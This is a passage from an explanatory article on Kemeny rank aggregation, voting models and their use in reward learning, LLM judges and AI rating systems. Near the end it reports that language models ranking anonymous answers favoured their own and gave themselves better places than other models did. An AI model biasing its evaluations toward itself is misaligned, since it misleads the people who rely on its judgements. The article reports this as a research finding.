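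A partial list of the tied rankings supports fewer conclusions than the full set. Someone who sees only dabc and bdac would notice that both put a above c, but the omitted ranking bcda puts c above a.

*Diversity in Kemeny Rank Aggregation* looks instead for rankings that are far apart. The user sets the number of rankings, the extra distance allowed, the minimum distance between any two rankings, and the minimum sum of all the distances between them. The sum alone is not enough, because a list could reach a high total by repeating two opposite rankings many times.

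On the five ballots, the two Kemeny rankings furthest apart are dabc and bcda, at distance 4. Allowing one more total disagreement than the minimum admits cbda, which disagrees with dabc on five of the six pairs. It ranks c over b, while all the closest rankings put b over c.

Widely separated rankings can both be close to the ballots only if the voters disagree. If two rankings are at distance D, each ballot's distances to them add up to at least D, so with n voters at least one ranking has a total of nD/2 or more. For dabc and bcda this bound is 10, and each has a total of 13.

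*Diversity of Structured Domains via k-Kemeny Scores* (2025) studies the *k-Kemeny* problem, which is to choose k rankings that minimize the sum of the voters' distances to the nearest one. The goal is to cover the voters rather than the set of tied rankings.

| Rankings published for the five ballots | Sum of distances from each ballot to the nearest |
|---|---|
| any one Kemeny ranking | 13 |
| dabc and bcda, the two furthest apart | 9 |
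| all three Kemeny rankings | 7 |
| bcda and dacb, a best pair for k = 2 | 7 |

The best pair includes dacb, which is not a Kemeny ranking. Nor is the pair unique, since nine pairs reach a total of 7.

### A distribution in place of one ranking

A list of rankings does not show how many voters each one represents. Clémençon and Irurozki (2026), in *Beyond Kemeny Medians*, propose publishing a *consensus ranking distribution*. They divide the ballots into groups, find a Kemeny ranking for each group, and weight it by the group's share of the voters. The result is an ordinary Kemeny ranking if there is only one group, and the full set of votes if every different ballot has its own group.

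The COAST algorithm splits the ballots into groups by whether they rank one particular alternative above another. It tries every pair of alternatives and picks the one that leaves the ballots within each group most alike, then splits the groups again until the remaining variation falls below a chosen limit. In a test on artificial rankings of 50 items drawn from eight clusters, the variation no longer fell sharply once the algorithm had found the right number of groups.

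For the five ballots, the best first question is whether b is above c (asking about b and d gives the same groups). Three voters put b above c (abcd, bcda and bdac) and two put it below (cdab and dacb). Each group again has three closest rankings, but within each group they agree on the position of b. It is first in all three for the larger group (bacd, bcda and bdac) and last in all three for the smaller group (cdab, dcab and dacb). Reporting this split shows that b divides the voters, which the Kemeny tie does not show, but it does not settle whom a committee should appoint.

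The distribution uses the whole ballots, so it can distinguish electorates that the Kemeny rule cannot. For example, an electorate of one abcd, two dabc and two cbda has the same pair counts as the original five ballots. The first split gives dabc a weight of 60 per cent and cbda 40 per cent, and each is the only closest ranking for its group. The average distance from a ballot to its group's ranking is 0.6, compared with 1.4 for the original five.

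*A consensus set for the aggregation of partial rankings* (2025) describes a related report, a set of weighted weak orders that together come as close as possible to the table of pairwise preferences. The method needs only that table, so it works even when the individual ballots are unavailable, but it must give these two electorates the same report.

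## What the ranking means when voters err and when they disagree

Five judges ranking four skaters and five friends ranking four restaurants could submit the same ballots: abcd, bcda, bdac, cdab and dacb. The Kemeny rule would then return dabc, bdac and bcda as tied rankings for both groups. The result and the tie would mean different things, though, because the judges may be trying to observe who skated better than whom and making some errors, while the friends may just like different food.

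### Voters who see a true order with error

Suppose that a correct order exists and that each voter compares every pair of alternatives. Each comparison is right with the same probability p, which is above one half, and every comparison is independent of all the others. If a ranking agrees with A of the voters' comparisons and contradicts D of them, then the probability of getting exactly these votes when that ranking is the true order is:

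p^A × (1 − p)^D

A and D add up to the total number of comparisons, so a ranking with one fewer contradiction has one more agreement and makes the votes p/(1 − p) times as likely. Because p is above one half, this factor is above 1. The ranking that makes the votes most likely is therefore the Kemeny ranking, which contradicts the fewest comparisons. Young published this result in 1988. It does not depend on the exact value of p.

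Harvard lecture notes by Singh and de Raaij (2026), *The Epistemic Approach to Voting*, use an example with 25 voters to show how the argument settles the meaning of Condorcet's proposal. The majorities are c over d with 18 votes, a over d with 17, b over c with 16, a over c with 15, d over b with 14 and b over a with 13. If we reverse the weakest majorities one by one until no cycle remains, we reverse b over a and then d over b. This gives abcd, which agrees with 89 of the voters' pairwise comparisons. The first reversal was unnecessary, because reversing only d over b gives bacd, which agrees with 90. If voters are right three times in four, these votes are three times as likely under bacd as under abcd.

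Voters who judge each pair separately can contradict themselves. With p = 2/3 and three alternatives, 22 per cent of them would report a cycle. The *Mallows model*, named after the statistician Colin Mallows, who described it in 1957, is what remains when every voter who reports a cycle starts again. A voter then submits a given ranking with probability

φ^(distance from the true order) / Z

where φ = (1 − p)/p and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each disagreement with the truth makes a ballot less likely by the factor φ. If the true order is abc and φ = 0.5 (so p = 2/3), a voter submits abc with probability 8/21, acb or bac with 4/21 each, bca or cab with 2/21 each, and cba with 1/21.

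Removing the cycles makes some comparisons more accurate. Voters in this example still put a above b two-thirds of the time, but they put a above c 76 per cent of the time. Alternatives that are far apart in the true order are therefore somewhat easier to rank correctly, even though the model starts by assuming that every pair is equally hard to compare.

### Which alternative is most likely to be the best

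The probability of the votes under a given true order depends only on that order's total distance to the ballots, so tied Kemeny rankings are always equally likely, but their winners need not be. To compare the winners, suppose all 24 orders were equally likely before the vote (a uniform prior) and φ = 0.5. Each extra disagreement then halves an order's probability. In the table, an order at distance 17 counts as 1, so an order at distance 13 counts as 16.

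| First place | Distances of the six orders | Sum of weights | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | 13, 13, 14, 15, 16, 16 | 48 | 36% |
| d | 13, 14, 14, 15, 15, 16 | 42 | 31% |
| c | 14, 14, 15, 16, 17, 17 | 24 | 18% |
| a | 14, 15, 15, 16, 16, 17 | 21 | 16% |

The weights add up to 135, so each of the three Kemeny rankings has a probability of 16/135, or 12 per cent. "Most likely" is a weak claim with so few voters, since there is a 64 per cent chance that none of the three is the true order. All three rank d above a and b above c, but the probability that the true order does so is 76 per cent for the first comparison and 67 per cent for the second.

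Unlike the Kemeny ranking, these figures depend on how accurate the voters are. At p = 3/4, the probability for b rises to 42.5 per cent and the probability for d to 32.5 per cent. But b stays ahead of d at any accuracy above one half, so someone who has to appoint one person and believes a true order exists has a reason to choose b.

Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2014), in *A Statistical Decision-Theoretic Framework for Social Choice*, studied the rule that elects the alternative most likely to be the best, an idea they trace to Young. The rule treats all voters alike and all alternatives alike, but it can pass over an alternative that most voters put first. Take the earlier example in which three voters submit abc and two submit bca. The only Kemeny ranking is abc. If the voters are poor judges, with φ = 0.8 (right about 56 per cent of the time), then b is the best alternative with probability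 44 per cent and a with 41 per cent. The three-to-two majorities for a over b and over c are weak evidence, but all five voters put b above c. Young noted that, contrary to Condorcet's claim, a majority winner is not always the most probable best choice, and that the Borda rule can give the better estimate.

Finding the most probable winner is at least as hard as finding a Kemeny ranking if the truth must be an order. It becomes easy if the truth may contain cycles, as Azari Soufiani and colleagues showed, because each pair can then be judged on its own. *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational* studies the same problem. With φ = 0.5, a majority of 3 to 2 is right with probability 2/3 and a majority of 4 to 1 with probability 8/9. The probability that b beats all the others is 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or 15 per cent. It is 10 per cent for d, 7 for c and 5 for a. In the remaining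 63 per cent of cases no alternative beats all the others.

### Choosing by the cost of a mistake

The most likely order is the best choice only if all mistakes are equally bad. Gordon and Truchon (2007), in *Social Choice, Optimal Inference and Figure Skating*, point out that this assumption is strange, because it makes returning dcba no worse than returning abdc when the true order is abcd. They propose calculating the probability that each possible order is the true one, then returning the ranking with the smallest expected loss, where the loss measures how bad a given mistake would be.

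If the loss is the Kendall tau distance from the true order, this method breaks the tie on the five ballots. With φ = 0.5, the expected distance is 2.36 for bdac and 2.58 for both dabc and bcda, and no ranking has a lower expected distance than bdac. This is because bdac lies between the other two, so if one of them is the true order, bdac is closer to it than the other is. The posterior probabilities also disagree with some of the majorities. For example, three of the five voters prefer a to b, but b is above a in the true order with probability 56 per cent, because the strong majority for d over a makes a lower position for a more likely.

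For figure skating, Gordon and Truchon prefer a loss that gives more weight to mistakes near the top. With four skaters, the loss from swapping the first two is 20 per cent of the loss from reversing the whole order. It is 15 per cent for swapping the middle two and 10 per cent for the last two. This loss also selects bdac on the five ballots.

They applied the method to 12 competitions at the 1994 and 2002 Winter Olympics. With up to 28 skaters there are too many orders to examine, so they used a program that moved randomly between orders, visiting likely ones more often, and compared only the orders it visited. Their results matched the official top three every time. By their measure, the Kemeny ranking had a higher expected loss than their own choice in six competitions, by between 8 and 112 per cent. In the other six it was as good or slightly better. It could be better only because 5,000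 draws did not always reach the best order. When several rankings tied under the Kemeny rule, they used the best of them, so the comparison favours the rule.

### How many voters a reliable answer takes

If every majority is right, the Kemeny ranking is the true order, and under the Mallows model this becomes very likely as voters are added. The chance that a majority of n voters is wrong or tied on a given pair is at most e^(−2n(p − ½)²). With m alternatives there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so the chance that any majority is wrong or tied is at most m(m − 1)/2 times that bound. Setting this product equal to 5 per cent gives a sufficient number of voters, which at p = 2/3 is 87 for four alternatives and 208 for a hundred. The number grows only with the logarithm of the number of alternatives, but it is very sensitive to voters' skill. At p = 0.55, it is 958 for four alternatives.

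Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*, proved that the number of ballots needed to recover the true ranking grows logarithmically with the number of alternatives for every rule that returns the majority order when there is one, and that no rule can achieve slower growth. Counting only first places requires far more ballots. At φ = 0.5, the worst of ten alternatives comes first on about one ballot in 1,000, and the worst of twenty on about one in a million, so telling the last two apart takes a very large electorate.

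They also proved that, for any number of alternatives and any required confidence, no rule needs fewer voters than the Kemeny rule that breaks ties uniformly at random. Any way of choosing among the tied rankings gives the same accuracy averaged over all possible true orders, because the tied rankings are equally likely to be the true order. But a fixed priority list is more accurate for some true orders than for others, while the random choice is equally accurate for all.

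This advantage over other sensible rules matters most for small panels and is small when there are many voters. *Federated Aggregation of Mallows Rankings* (2024) shows that sorting by Borda points also finds the true order with a number of voters that grows logarithmically. Caragiannis and colleagues found that, as the number of voters grows, the Kemeny and Borda rules both converge on the true order under any model in which ballots further from that order are less likely.

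### Equal skill and independence

The derivation of Young's result assumes that voters are equally skilled, that all pairs are equally hard, and that errors are independent. Even small differences in skill can change the answer. If voters differ in skill, each voter's distance from a ranking should be weighted in proportion to the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is that voter's probability of ordering a pair correctly. A voter who is right 90 per cent of the time then counts about 5.4 times as much as one who is right 60 per cent of the time. In the five-ballot example, suppose that the voter who submitted abcd is right more than about 72 per cent of the time and the other four are right two-thirds of the time. Then abcd becomes the single most likely order, and the three-way tie disappears.

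Gordon and Truchon estimated the probability that a figure skating judge ranks two competitors in the correct order, given how many places truly separate them. In the women's short programme of 2002, it was about 67 per cent for skaters one place apart and 72 per cent for skaters ten places apart, which is close to Young's assumption that it is constant. In the pairs' long programme of the same year, it was 81 per cent for pairs one place apart and 92 per cent for pairs two places apart. In simulations, Truchon and Gordon found that the Borda rule does well when accuracy rises with distance and poorly when it is constant.

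Judges were also biased towards their own country's skaters in all 12 competitions. The estimates for the women's long programme of 2002 imply that a neutral judge would correctly order two skaters who are next to each other in the ranking 71 per cent of the time, while a judge from the lower skater's country would do so only 53 per cent of the time.

Mao, Procaccia and Chen (2013), in *Better Human Computation Through Principled Voting*, ran voting experiments with paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and found that people's errors can differ from those that popular models predict. Estimating the model along with the order partly addresses this problem. *Mallows Model with Learned Distance Metrics* (2025) proves that the estimated order still converges to the true one when the data are also used to estimate how quickly a ballot's probability falls with its distance from the true order,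 provided that the ballots are drawn independently from a single Mallows model.

Adding voters cannot make up for a lack of independence in their judgements. Suppose that 51 people copy one reviewer who prefers a to b, while 50 people who judged for themselves all prefer b. The Kemeny rule puts a first. If everyone's judgement is equally good, the 51 votes for a amount to one piece of evidence and the 50 votes for b amount to fifty. If more people copied the reviewer, the majority for a would be larger but no more reliable.

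A few methods try to allow for such electorates. Hosseini and Mandal (2024), in *Surprisingly Popular Voting for Concentric Rank-Order Models*, studied a method that asks voters both to vote and to predict how others will vote, then favours answers that turn out more popular than predicted. They give conditions under which it finds the true order even when experts are a minority. *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics* (2021) considers electorates in which a small share of the ballots do not come from the Mallows model. If a method sees only a few of each voter's comparisons, the error these ballots can cause grows with the number of alternatives. The authors suggest that the same limit applies to methods that use only the order of pairs, and conclude that avoiding this growth in error requires the full rankings.

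### Voters who want different things

In *The Social Contract*, Rousseau held that an outvoted citizen was mistaken about the general will. Friends who disagree about restaurants, however, are not mistaken, so Lu and Boutilier (2010), in *The Unavailable Candidate Model*, find it hard to justify the Kemeny rule as a way to recover a true order when voters' preferences really differ. The remaining justification is that the rule minimizes total disagreement with the voters.

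Whether that is a good aim depends on what the ranking is for. Lu and Boutilier derive it for one use. A committee ranks job candidates, some of whom then turn out to be unavailable, and hires the highest-ranked one who is left. A member is dissatisfied if this is not the available person they liked best. When almost all candidates are likely to drop out, the only case that matters is when two remain, and minimising dissatisfaction is then the same as minimising Kendall tau distance. In general, the Kemeny ranking can cause twice as much dissatisfaction as the best ranking. On the five ballots, if each candidate has the same chance of dropping out, bdac and bcda are equally good and dabc is worse, because b is the favourite of two members and each of the other candidates is the favourite of one.

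Voters may also be unsure of their own preferences. Procaccia and Shah, in *Optimal Aggregation of Uncertain Preferences*, still minimize total disagreement but let each voter state how likely they are to prefer x to y. Adding up these probabilities gives the weights for an ordinary feedback arc set problem. Asking a random sample of voters about each pair is enough to come within a chosen percentage of the minimum disagreement, and the sample size does not depend on the size of the electorate.

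Ignoring voters' uncertainty can change the result even if all voters are equally unsure. When they are all nearly indifferent, the best ranking minimises the sum of two terms. The first is smaller when alternatives with more Borda points are ranked higher. The second counts disagreements with the voters' most likely rankings, so a clear majority can outweigh a small lead in points. If the five ballots were tentative rankings of this kind, bdac would be the only best ranking.

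The ballots may be only a sample from a larger population. Clémençon and Irurozki report that a Kemeny ranking computed from N sampled ballots has an average distance to the population's ballots that exceeds the minimum by an amount of order 1/√N, whatever the population looks like. If the population's majorities contain no cycle and all exceed one half by some fixed amount, the excess falls to order 1/N, and neither result assumes that a true order exists.

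### A majority that votes alike takes every pair

If more than half of the voters submit the same ranking, that ranking has a majority on every pair and is the only Kemeny ranking. For example, if 60 voters submit abc and 40 submit cba, the only Kemeny ranking is abc.

| Result | Pairs on which the 60 get their way | Pairs on which the 40 do | Total distance | Sum of squared distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
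| abc | 3 | 0 | 120 | 360 |
| acb | 2 | 1 | 140 | 220 |
| bac | 2 | 1 | 140 | 220 |
| bca | 1 | 2 | 160 | 280 |
| cab | 1 | 2 | 160 | 280 |
| cba | 0 | 3 | 180 | 540 |

When a majority of voters rank abc and the rest rank cba, the Kemeny rule returns abc, even if the split is 51 to 49. Under the squared Kemeny rule, a voter's three disagreements with a ranking count nine times as much as a single one. That rule therefore returns a tie between acb and bac if the majority is less than five-sixths of the voters, and abc alone if it is more.

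These ballots also give some evidence about which reading applies. In the Mallows model with abc as the true order, acb and bac are at least as likely as cba, so no value of φ fits an electorate with 40 voters for cba and none for acb or bac. Either the camps want different things, or the errors are not independent.

Lederer and colleagues compare the Kemeny rule to a median and the squared rule to a mean, and in one kind of electorate this is literally true. In their example, eleven rankings of five alternatives are numbered 0 to 10. Each is one swap from the next, and the last is the reverse of the first. Thirty per cent of the voters are at 0, 30 per cent at 2, 10 per cent at 4 and 30 per cent at 10. The Kemeny rule returns the ranking at 2, which is the median, and the squared rule returns the one at 4, which is the average. The median would still be at 2 if the voters at 10 had been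 at 4 instead.

The Kemeny rule can return the exact reverse of a ranking that has less than half of the weight. Under the squared rule, the result's distance from a ranking with a share α of the weight is at most √((1 − α)/α) times the number of pairs. This bound is loose, since a ranking with 80 per cent of the weight is guaranteed to match the result on only half of the pairs. Lederer and colleagues computed the exact worst-case distance for six alternatives and found that it falls roughly linearly as the ranking's weight grows.

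The squared rule is therefore proportional for two camps but not in general. *Proportional Representation in Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2025) presents the Proportional Sequential Borda rule, which is designed to guarantee that every ballot agrees with the result on a share of all pairs at least as large as its share of the weight. With five alternatives and two opposite camps of 60 and 40 per cent, the result must agree with the smaller camp on at least four of the ten pairs. A more complicated version, the Flow-adjusting Borda rule, extends the protection to groups of similar ballots, which matters because few voters in most electorates submit identical rankings.

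The guarantee is weaker when the ballots are similar, because it counts the pairs on which everyone agrees. In the hotel example, the price and review rankings disagree on 10 of the 15 pairs. If reviews have 30 per cent of the weight, the guarantee requires agreement with the review ranking on 4.5 pairs. The price ranking alone meets this, because it agrees with the review ranking on 5. The squared rule also follows the review ranking on 3 of the 10 disputed pairs.

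### Arguments for majority rule

Young and Levenglick rejected the squared rule because the median satisfies Condorcet's principle and the mean does not. In the table, bac puts b first against the wishes of 60 voters in 100 and adds 20 disagreements. In an election for a single office, most people would find it hard to justify that result to those 60 voters.

The median also gives voters less reason to exaggerate. Suppose two voters prefer bac and one prefers cba. The squared rule returns bca. If one of the first two submits abc instead, exaggerating their disagreement with the third voter, the rule returns bac, their real ranking. The Kemeny rule returns bac from the honest ballots. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) shows that, with three alternatives, the Kemeny rule follows the majority order whenever there is one, and no voter can get a result closer to their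 real ranking by submitting a false ballot. Under a few mild further conditions, any rule with both properties must return a Kemeny ranking.

Lederer and colleagues accept majority rule for elections and for finding a true order, but they object to it for rankings that people use as a whole. The traveller who gave price 60 per cent of the weight also asked for reviews to count, and the Kemeny rule ignores them. They make a similar case for a hiring list, where nobody yet knows which applicants will accept, and for a group of friends ranking music. A full ranking settles many comparisons at once, so a bare majority that wins all of them gets much more than it would from a single vote.

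The reply is convincing for weighted criteria, since criteria have no majority rights and do not submit false ballots. For people, its strength depends on whether the lower places matter. If only first place has consequences, sharing out the pairs may give the minority its preferred order of second and third place, which is worth nothing to it, while the ranking bac takes first place away from the majority's favourite.

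### What a tie means in each case

If a true order exists, at most one of the three rankings tied on the five ballots is right. More independent voters of the same skill would almost certainly break the tie. Until then, it makes sense to break it using information about the truth, such as a better estimate of each voter's skill or an earlier opinion about the alternatives, or by considering how harmful each kind of mistake would be. Picking the tied ranking with the smallest sum of squared distances to the ballots has no such justification, because under the Mallows model only the total distance bears on which order is true.

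If the voters want different things, there is no correct ranking to discover. Choosing bcda instead of dabc reduces the disagreements of the voter who submitted bcda from four to none, increases those of the voter who submitted dacb from one to five, and leaves the other three voters equally well off. The total is the same, so the choice affects only how the disagreements are distributed among the voters, and the largest or the squared distance is a relevant criterion.

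If every ballot is copied ten times, the same three rankings stay tied, but the effect of the extra ballots depends on whether voters err or disagree. For judges who make independent errors, with φ = 0.5, the probability that the true order is one of the three tied rankings rises from 36 to 99.8 per cent, and b is then the best with probability two-thirds. For friends choosing a restaurant, the same conflict now involves fifty people instead of five, and they are no closer to settling the tie.

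## Consensus rankings from the people and models that rate AI output

Developers of language models also combine many people's judgements, but they rarely have complete ballots. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a common way to train these models, a rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use these choices to fit a *reward model*, which gives any response a numerical score. Further training then makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring responses.

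Each rater compares only a few pairs, and different raters see different pairs. The majority on a pair may therefore consist of one vote, and nobody can check whether a rater's own preferences contain a cycle. The list of alternatives isn't fixed either, since a language model can always write another response. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the scores must carry over to responses, prompts and people outside the sample.

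Kemeny's distance still makes sense for such data, as the number of comparisons that a ranking contradicts. Standard reward learning minimises something else.

### Bradley–Terry scores and the Borda count

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It gives each response x a score r(x) and predicts that x beats y with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y))))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred, and a response that leads by 1 has a 73 per cent chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible.

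If raters compare every pair equally often and the model can give each response any score, the fitted scores put the responses in Borda order. At the best fit, the model predicts as many wins for each response as it actually had, because otherwise changing its score would improve the fit. If x has a higher score than y, the model predicts that x does better than y against every opponent, so x must have more actual wins and therefore more Borda points.

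On the five ballots, b and d tie for first under the Borda count, and the fitted model puts them 0.2 ahead of a and c. Many developers instead take a majority vote on each pair first and fit the model only to the winners, which produces the Copeland order, as Halpern and colleagues note.

| Pair | Voters who prefer the first | Prediction, fitted to all votes | Prediction, fitted to majority winners |
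|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 60% | 45% | 50% |
| a, c | 60% | 50% | 75% |
| a, d | 20% | 45% | 75% |
| b, c | 60% | 55% | 75% |
| b, d | 60% | 50% | 75% |
| c, d | 60% | 45% | 50% |

The scores fitted to all votes contradict the majorities for a over b and for c over d. The scores fitted to majority winners imply a 75 per cent chance that a beats d, although only one voter in five prefers a to d.

Scores can contradict a majority even when there is no cycle. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) uses the electorate with three ballots abc and two bca, with colours in place of letters. The Borda count puts b first although a majority prefers a, so the fitted model also scores b higher and predicts that b beats a 58 per cent of the time. Without c, the same voters would put a first. Language models often write many versions of the same answer, and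 each near-copy of c in the sample would widen b's lead.

Later training magnifies small gaps in score. In the ideal case, it multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(β × score), where β sets how strongly training favours high scores. With β = 10, b's lead of 0.2 on the five ballots multiplies its probability relative to a by about seven.

### When the scores respect majorities

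If the raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the fitted scores reproduce the correct share for every pair, and the majority's choice always has the higher score. Fitting the model to majority winners also gives the majority order if the majorities form no cycle, because the Copeland order then matches it.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) cites a proof by Xiao and colleagues that standard training respects majorities if a single rater judges each comparison. With one vote per comparison, counting votes and counting pairwise victories give the same result. But when opinion splits 3 to 2, a rater chosen at random sides with the minority two times in five, so agreeing with the collected labels does not guarantee agreeing with most people.

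### Cycles become near certain as responses multiply

Scores put the responses in an order, so no set of scores can agree with majorities that form a cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that with n responses the probability of a cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The theorem assumes at least three raters, each with a strict ranking of all the responses, drawn independently at random.

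The rankings may all be equally likely, or they may follow the *Luce model*, in which each response has a weight. A rater ranks the responses from the top down, choosing each one from those remaining with probability proportional to its weight. The weights must stay between two positive limits that don't depend on the number of responses.

A rough calculation for three raters with random rankings shows how cycles become more likely as the number of responses grows. Any three responses form a cycle with probability 1/18. A hundred responses can be split into 33 separate triples, and a random ranking orders each triple independently of the others. The chance that none of the 33 is a cycle is (17/18)³³, or about 15 per cent. With 300 responses, which give 100 triples, it is about 0.3 per cent.

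The theorem matters less for training than a reader of its abstract might think, because developers usually compare a handful of responses to each prompt, not hundreds. It also limits the weights so that no response is overwhelmingly worse than another, although real samples may include nonsense. And it holds the number of raters fixed. If the responses are fixed instead and their weights all differ, adding raters eventually makes the majorities match the order of the weights, and the cycles disappear. Even when a cycle exists, scores may agree with nearly all the majorities. Slater's count of reversed arrows measures how many majorities the scores contradict, and the theorem does not bound that number.

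Whether a cycle affects a reward model also depends on the model's *features*, the numerical description of a response from which it computes the score. Suppose x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each with two-thirds of the votes. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a two-thirds share requires a lead of ln 2 in score, so the three leads would add up to 3 ln 2. No scores can produce all three leads, because the differences between scores add up to 0 around a loop. If the features do not distinguish x from z, both get the same score and the conflict disappears, but so does the information that raters prefer z to x.

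Dong and colleagues prove that a reward model's excess error is the sum of the error from what its features leave out and the error from preferences that no scores could fit. Richer features reduce the first part but can expose more cycles. In tests with ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot responses, the total error was often lowest with an intermediate number of features.

### Removing cycles from an AI judge's verdicts

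Many developers use a language model as the judge instead of human raters, and a single judge's verdicts can also form cycles. In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had several models compare all six pairs among four responses to each prompt. GPT-5.2's verdicts contained a cycle for 5.0 per cent of prompts, and DeepSeek-V3.2's did for 8.2 per cent.

Qwen3-32B, the judge used for training, had cycle rates between 2.3 and 6.7 per cent under four versions of its instructions. A lower rate did not mean a better judge, since the version with the lowest rate agreed with the human choice in 76.8 per cent of comparisons and the version with the highest rate agreed in 85.7 per cent. Cautious instructions lower the cycle rate by producing more ties, which cannot form cycles.

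*Topological Consensus Rewards* repairs the judge's verdicts during training. The language model writes several responses to a prompt, and the judge compares every pair. A greedy feedback arc set algorithm then ranks the responses and deletes every verdict that contradicts the ranking. The reward for each response is its remaining wins minus its remaining losses.

Liu and colleagues trained the model Qwen3-14B on 1,000 prompts, with five runs per method, and tested it on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests.

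| Treatment of the judge's verdicts | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| Model before this training | 49.1 ± 0.5 |
| Share of wins, with cycles left in | 51.6 ± 1.0 |
| Random verdicts removed to break cycles | 51.6 ± 0.9 |
| Cycle-making verdicts reversed | 51.0 ± 1.0 |
| Least-squares ranking | 52.5 ± 1.0 |
| Cycle-making verdicts removed | 52.9 ± 1.1 |

Removing the verdicts gained 1.3 points over leaving the cycles in, little more than the variation between runs. Least-squares ranking, which doesn't require deciding which verdicts are wrong, came within 0.4 points of that result. A large gain would be surprising because the repair changes nothing for prompts without cycles, where wins minus losses and shares of wins put the responses in the same order.

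### Testing whether the cycles are noise

The method assumes that the responses have a true order and that cycles come from random errors. If each verdict is right with the same probability p, above one half, then a wrong verdict between two widely separated responses usually forms cycles with the responses between them. In simulations with 8 to 12 responses and p between 0.7 and 0.9, 85 per cent of the verdicts the method deleted were wrong, compared with 20 per cent of all verdicts. The simulations rely on the same assumptions, so they do not test whether those assumptions hold for real verdicts.

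Under the best-performing instructions, the judge disagreed with the human choice in 14.3 per cent of comparisons. If these were independent errors, equally likely on every pair, roughly 34 per cent of prompts with four responses would have a cycle, or somewhat fewer allowing for ties. Only 6.7 per cent did, which is what independent errors would produce at a rate of 2 or 3 per cent. Most of the disagreements must therefore be either consistent, such as a steady preference for longer answers, or confined to responses so close in quality that an error seldom creates a cycle, and removing cycles corrects neither kind.

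Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a judge who weighs several qualities may have a real cyclic preference, since one response can be more accurate and another more creative. In such cases, their method would delete valid verdicts.

Random errors in a judge's comparisons change between runs, while lasting contradictions recur, so repeating the comparisons is one way to tell them apart. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (*Can LLMs Rank?*, 2026) measured both cycles within a run and agreement between runs when three language models prioritised households for homelessness services and patients for emergency care. Llama's judgments contained the fewest cycles, but Qwen's rankings changed least from run to run.

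In their simulations, where errors were most common between nearly equal cases, the verdicts became more consistent as the number of cases grew. On the real cases, consistency levelled off, while the rankings from separate runs kept becoming more alike. This suggests that the errors were not confined to close calls. The cycles may still not be genuine, because a constant error rate p on every pair would also make the share of cyclic triples level off, at p(1 − p).

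### Soft Condorcet Optimization

The Kemeny rule returns an order without scores, and it is too slow for thousands of alternatives. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, turn it into a rating system for AI systems and game players. When a voter prefers x to y, Kemeny's cost jumps from 0 to 1 as y's rating passes x's. They replace this jump with a smooth curve:

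1 / (1 + e^((r(x) − r(y))/τ))

A smaller τ makes the curve steeper. A program can reduce the total loss by adjusting the ratings in small steps, using ballots that cover only some of the alternatives.

The smooth penalty for a contradicted comparison is never more than 1, however far apart the ratings are, while the Bradley–Terry penalty keeps growing with the gap. The two methods can therefore choose different winners. If three voters rank abc and two rank bca, the chess rating system Elo, which is based on the Bradley–Terry model, puts b first, while Soft Condorcet Optimization puts a first. Lanctot and colleagues prove that a Condorcet winner has the highest rating allowed when the total penalty is as low as possible. This doesn't guarantee the same result in the program's output, because the search can get stuck before it reaches that minimum.

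In tests on 865 sets of ballots with up to ten alternatives from the PrefLib library, the method's result disagreed with the Kemeny ranking on 0 to 4.3 per cent of pairs on average, depending on the number of alternatives. On larger sets with up to 500 alternatives, it ranked the Condorcet winner first, when one existed, at least 92 per cent of the time. With more than 500 alternatives, the figure fell to 56 per cent.

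In simulated four-player contests among 20 players, the method came closest to the true order when comparisons were scarce, with at least 59 per cent of the pairs never having met. The hardest test used 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, with 52,958 players. On games left out of the fitting, the ratings put an average of 8.1 of the 21 pairs in each result in the wrong order, compared with 8.3 for Elo. Random guessing would get 10.5 wrong, so neither predicts the games well. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) have since used the method to compare algorithms written by language models with 15 established ones.

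### Models that rank one another

In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply the Kemeny rule with language models as both voters and alternatives. Six models from 2024 answered each question, and each then ranked all six answers, including its own, without knowing which model had written them. Gao and colleagues used the Kemeny rule to combine the six rankings for each question, and compared the results with the models' places on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on pairs of responses.

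On a set of general questions, the median correlation with the human ranking was 0.571 for the Kemeny ranking, 0.514 for Borda and Copeland, and 0.371 for the best single model. The results varied so much between questions that the gap between the Kemeny and Borda correlations is weak evidence that either rule is better. Combining the ballots raised the correlation more than the choice of rule did.

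On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, averaging the Kemeny rankings over the whole benchmark gave a correlation of 0.941, compared with 0.319 for ranking the models by their share of correct answers. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, ranking by share of correct answers did slightly better, at 0.932 compared with 0.919. The results changed little when each model ranked only three of the six answers.

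The models favoured their own answers, and the Kemeny rule removed only part of this bias. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o gave itself an average place of 2.5, while the others gave it 2.9. Its average place in the Kemeny rankings was 2.4 with the models' ranks for themselves included and 2.7 without them. Claude 3.5 Haiku placed itself 0.9 places higher than the others did, but including the models' ranks for themselves made almost no difference to its average place in the Kemeny rankings.

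### Rewards that keep as many majorities as possible

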